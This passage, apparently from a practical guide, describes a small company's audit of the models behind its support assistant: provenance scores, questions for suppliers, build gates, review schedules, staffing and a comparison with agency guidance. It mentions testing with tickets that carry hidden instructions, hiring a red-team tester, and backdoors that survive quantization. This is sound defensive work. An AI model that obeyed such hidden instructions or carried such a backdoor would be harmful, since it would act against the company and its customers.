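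ETSI's rule is more practical for the company, but a team could write a justification for anything. The protection comes from the limits on what the model can do. If the company later wanted to let the hosted model send replies by itself, the missing information could become a reason to refuse.

The team can also grade its evidence before and after the audit, using the 0-to-3 scales in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026). The levels for origin are untracked, stated, documented, and cryptographically signed. The levels for version are floating, partly pinned, pinned, and pinned with verification.

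| Model | Origin before | Origin after | Version before | Version after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Embedding | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Hosted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The drafting model gets 2 for origin because the laboratory's signature covers the original, not the company's quantized copy. The hosted model can't get 3 for version, because the team has no files to verify.

### Questions for a supplier whose model nobody can inspect

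Some of these questions come from international guidance on AI supply-chain risks, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published and then revised with seven partner agencies in March 2026. Others are contract terms and items from the G7 list of AIBOM elements, reworded as questions. TechInformed also describes using the list this way.

| Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|
| Which exact version will answer our requests, and until when? | A snapshot name and a retirement date |
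| Will you warn us before you change the model, its precision or its filters? | A notice period in the contract |
| Which model is yours based on, and what data did you train it on? | The base model and at least the categories of data |
| How do you know that nobody has tampered with the training data or the weights? | Specific checks, with dates |
| Which safety and security tests did you run on this version? | Results, including the failures |
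| What happens to the text we send? | Where it goes, who can read it, how long it stays and whether you train on it |
| Which other companies handle our requests? | Their names, and proof that they have the same duties |
| How soon will you tell us about a break-in or a flaw? | A number of hours or days |
| What happens if you can no longer serve us? | A period in which the service continues while we switch |

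If a supplier refuses to answer the questions about training and testing, *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, the law firm Foley's advice to manufacturers, suggests having an independent reviewer examine the model, placing the information with a third party, or disclosing it in stages under stricter confidentiality. The firm also warns that a supplier's own statements may not be enough in a lawsuit or an official investigation. A small company will often have to accept a large provider's standard terms, so it may get most of its answers from published documents. It should save dated copies of them, because the provider can edit the originals.

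The last question matters even with a reliable provider. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, a hosted model from Anthropic, as reported in iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. A decision like this could force a customer abroad to find a replacement at short notice, even if the model hasn't changed.

### Build gates, schedules and new audits

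*Agentic process evidence* (2026), a paper about AI coding agents, proposes accepting or rejecting changes when a team merges, builds or releases its code, with no pass for a missing or unverifiable record. The same rule works for models. The build should stop if:

- a model's name has no full commit, or a hosted model's name is an alias
- a model file's hash is not on the approved list
- the program would load a pickle file or allow remote code
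- the chat template differs from the approved one
- a package has a known flaw with a fix available, and nobody has recorded an exception

These checks are quick and give the same result each time for the same files and advisories. Acceptance tests are slower and can fail by chance. Suppose hidden instructions succeed against the drafting model 1% of the time. A test with 200 tickets would then produce two successful attacks on average, but about 5% of the time it would produce five or more and fail. A company that ran the test on 20 builds a month would stop about one good build each month. The team therefore runs the acceptance tests only when a change could affect the model's behaviour, and a failure blocks that change from release.

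Other checks run on a schedule:

| How often | Check |
|---|---|
| Every night | Scan the packages in the released version |
| Every week | Look for new warnings, licence changes and deletions on the models' hub pages |
| Every month | Send the saved prompts to the hosted model, and review all exceptions |
| Every six months | Repeat the acceptance tests, and review the exposure ranking, the unknowns and the supplier's answers |

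Some events should reopen part of the audit immediately:

| Event | What the team repeats |
|---|---|
| The team wants a new version of a model | Every check for that model |
| Someone changes the template, the quantization or the model's instructions | The template check and the acceptance test |
| The assistant gains new powers, such as sending replies without approval | The exposure ranking, and the acceptance tests with stricter pass marks |
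| A hub, publisher or provider reports a break-in | The hashes, signatures and file scans, or the saved prompts for the hosted model |
| A publisher changes a licence or deletes a base model | The lineage and licence checks |
| The provider changes owner, announces a retirement date or faces new legal limits | The supplier questions, and a test of a replacement |

ETSI likewise recommends that developers treat a major update to an AI system as a new model version and test its security again.

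### Who does the work

The audit takes about 40 hours of work, including the new quantized copy, and the team divides it like this:

- One engineer runs the automatic checks and maintains the build gates.
- A second engineer, who didn't choose any of the models, reads the scan results and template differences before approval.
- The product manager owns the inventory, writes to suppliers and records each decision with its next review date.
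- The head of support chooses the test tickets and sets the pass marks with the product manager.
- An experienced member of the support staff grades the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

Either engineer can stop the launch, but only the product manager can accept a risk, and only in writing. The team writes a rollback plan before the launch, as the University of Oxford recommends. If the new drafting model fails, the assistant goes back to the last approved file. If the hosted model fails, staff answer the difficult tickets themselves.

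The team still needs outside help. ETSI recommends independent security testers with relevant skills, so the company pays one for two days to attack the assistant with hidden instructions. It also pays a lawyer for an hour to read the model licences. If it could afford only one, the tester would probably be more useful, because the engineers who wrote the assistant's instructions are likely to overlook the same attacks in testing that they overlooked when writing them.

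### A shorter version for a prototype

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* sorts its 191 requirements into three levels. Level 1 is for all AI applications, including internal tools. Level 2 is for production systems, especially those that deal with customers or personal data. Level 3 is for systems such as critical infrastructure. The finished assistant belongs at level 2, though a prototype that uses only made-up tickets could start at level 1.

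For such a prototype, the team could limit its audit to an hour (also an invented estimate):

1. Use only invented tickets, on a machine without real passwords or access to company systems.
2. Choose models from their original publishers, in safetensors format where possible, and leave remote code off.
3. Scan the packages and model files, and read any chat template.
4. Write down each model's name, commit and licence.
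5. Try 20 typical tickets and five with hidden instructions.
6. Name an owner, and agree that the full audit must happen before anyone uses a real ticket.

The last step is the easiest to forget, because a successful prototype can become a product without anyone deciding it should. Keeping real passwords off the machine helps, since somebody then has to ask for access before the prototype can read customers' tickets.

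### How the audit compares with published guidance

The Australian Cyber Security Centre first published its guidance in October 2025. In March 2026 it revised and expanded the text with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Centre's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new advice on assessing the supply chain, revising risk management, quarantining outside data and testing models' performance.

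The guidance covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services in turn. It leaves each organisation to decide which checks to do first, based on its own risk assessment. Many of its measures for models match those in the example audit, including safe file formats, hashes and signatures, a list of approved versions, and tests before and after launch.

The agencies' guidance also covers poisoned training data, AI chip firmware, staff training and incident response plans. The example company trains no models, so it can skip much of the advice on data, but it should add an incident plan. The guidance doesn't cover licences or chat templates. A company that followed only the guidance might not have found the added line in the drafting model's template until the acceptance test or later.

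The agencies also suggest that compressing or fine-tuning a model can disrupt some hidden malware and poisoning. The example team quantized its copy, but it shouldn't count this as a defence. Hughes and colleagues made much more drastic cuts to their models, and a backdoor still partly worked.

In advice published by SAFECode, an industry group for software security, Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft recommends creating an AIBOM after preparing the data, during training, at deployment, and whenever the model, its data or its dependencies change. The example company needs only the last two. For a closed model, Ngo expects that a customer may get only the supplier's name, the version and a file hash, but the example company doesn't get even the hash for its hosted model.

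Ngo also recommends that people review generated AIBOMs and fill in unknown values until the record is good enough for its purpose. This is sensible when the information exists somewhere in the company. For the hosted model's hidden trigger, someone following this advice might replace "unknown" with a guess, so reviewers should accept "unknown" as a complete entry if it comes with a reason and a review date.
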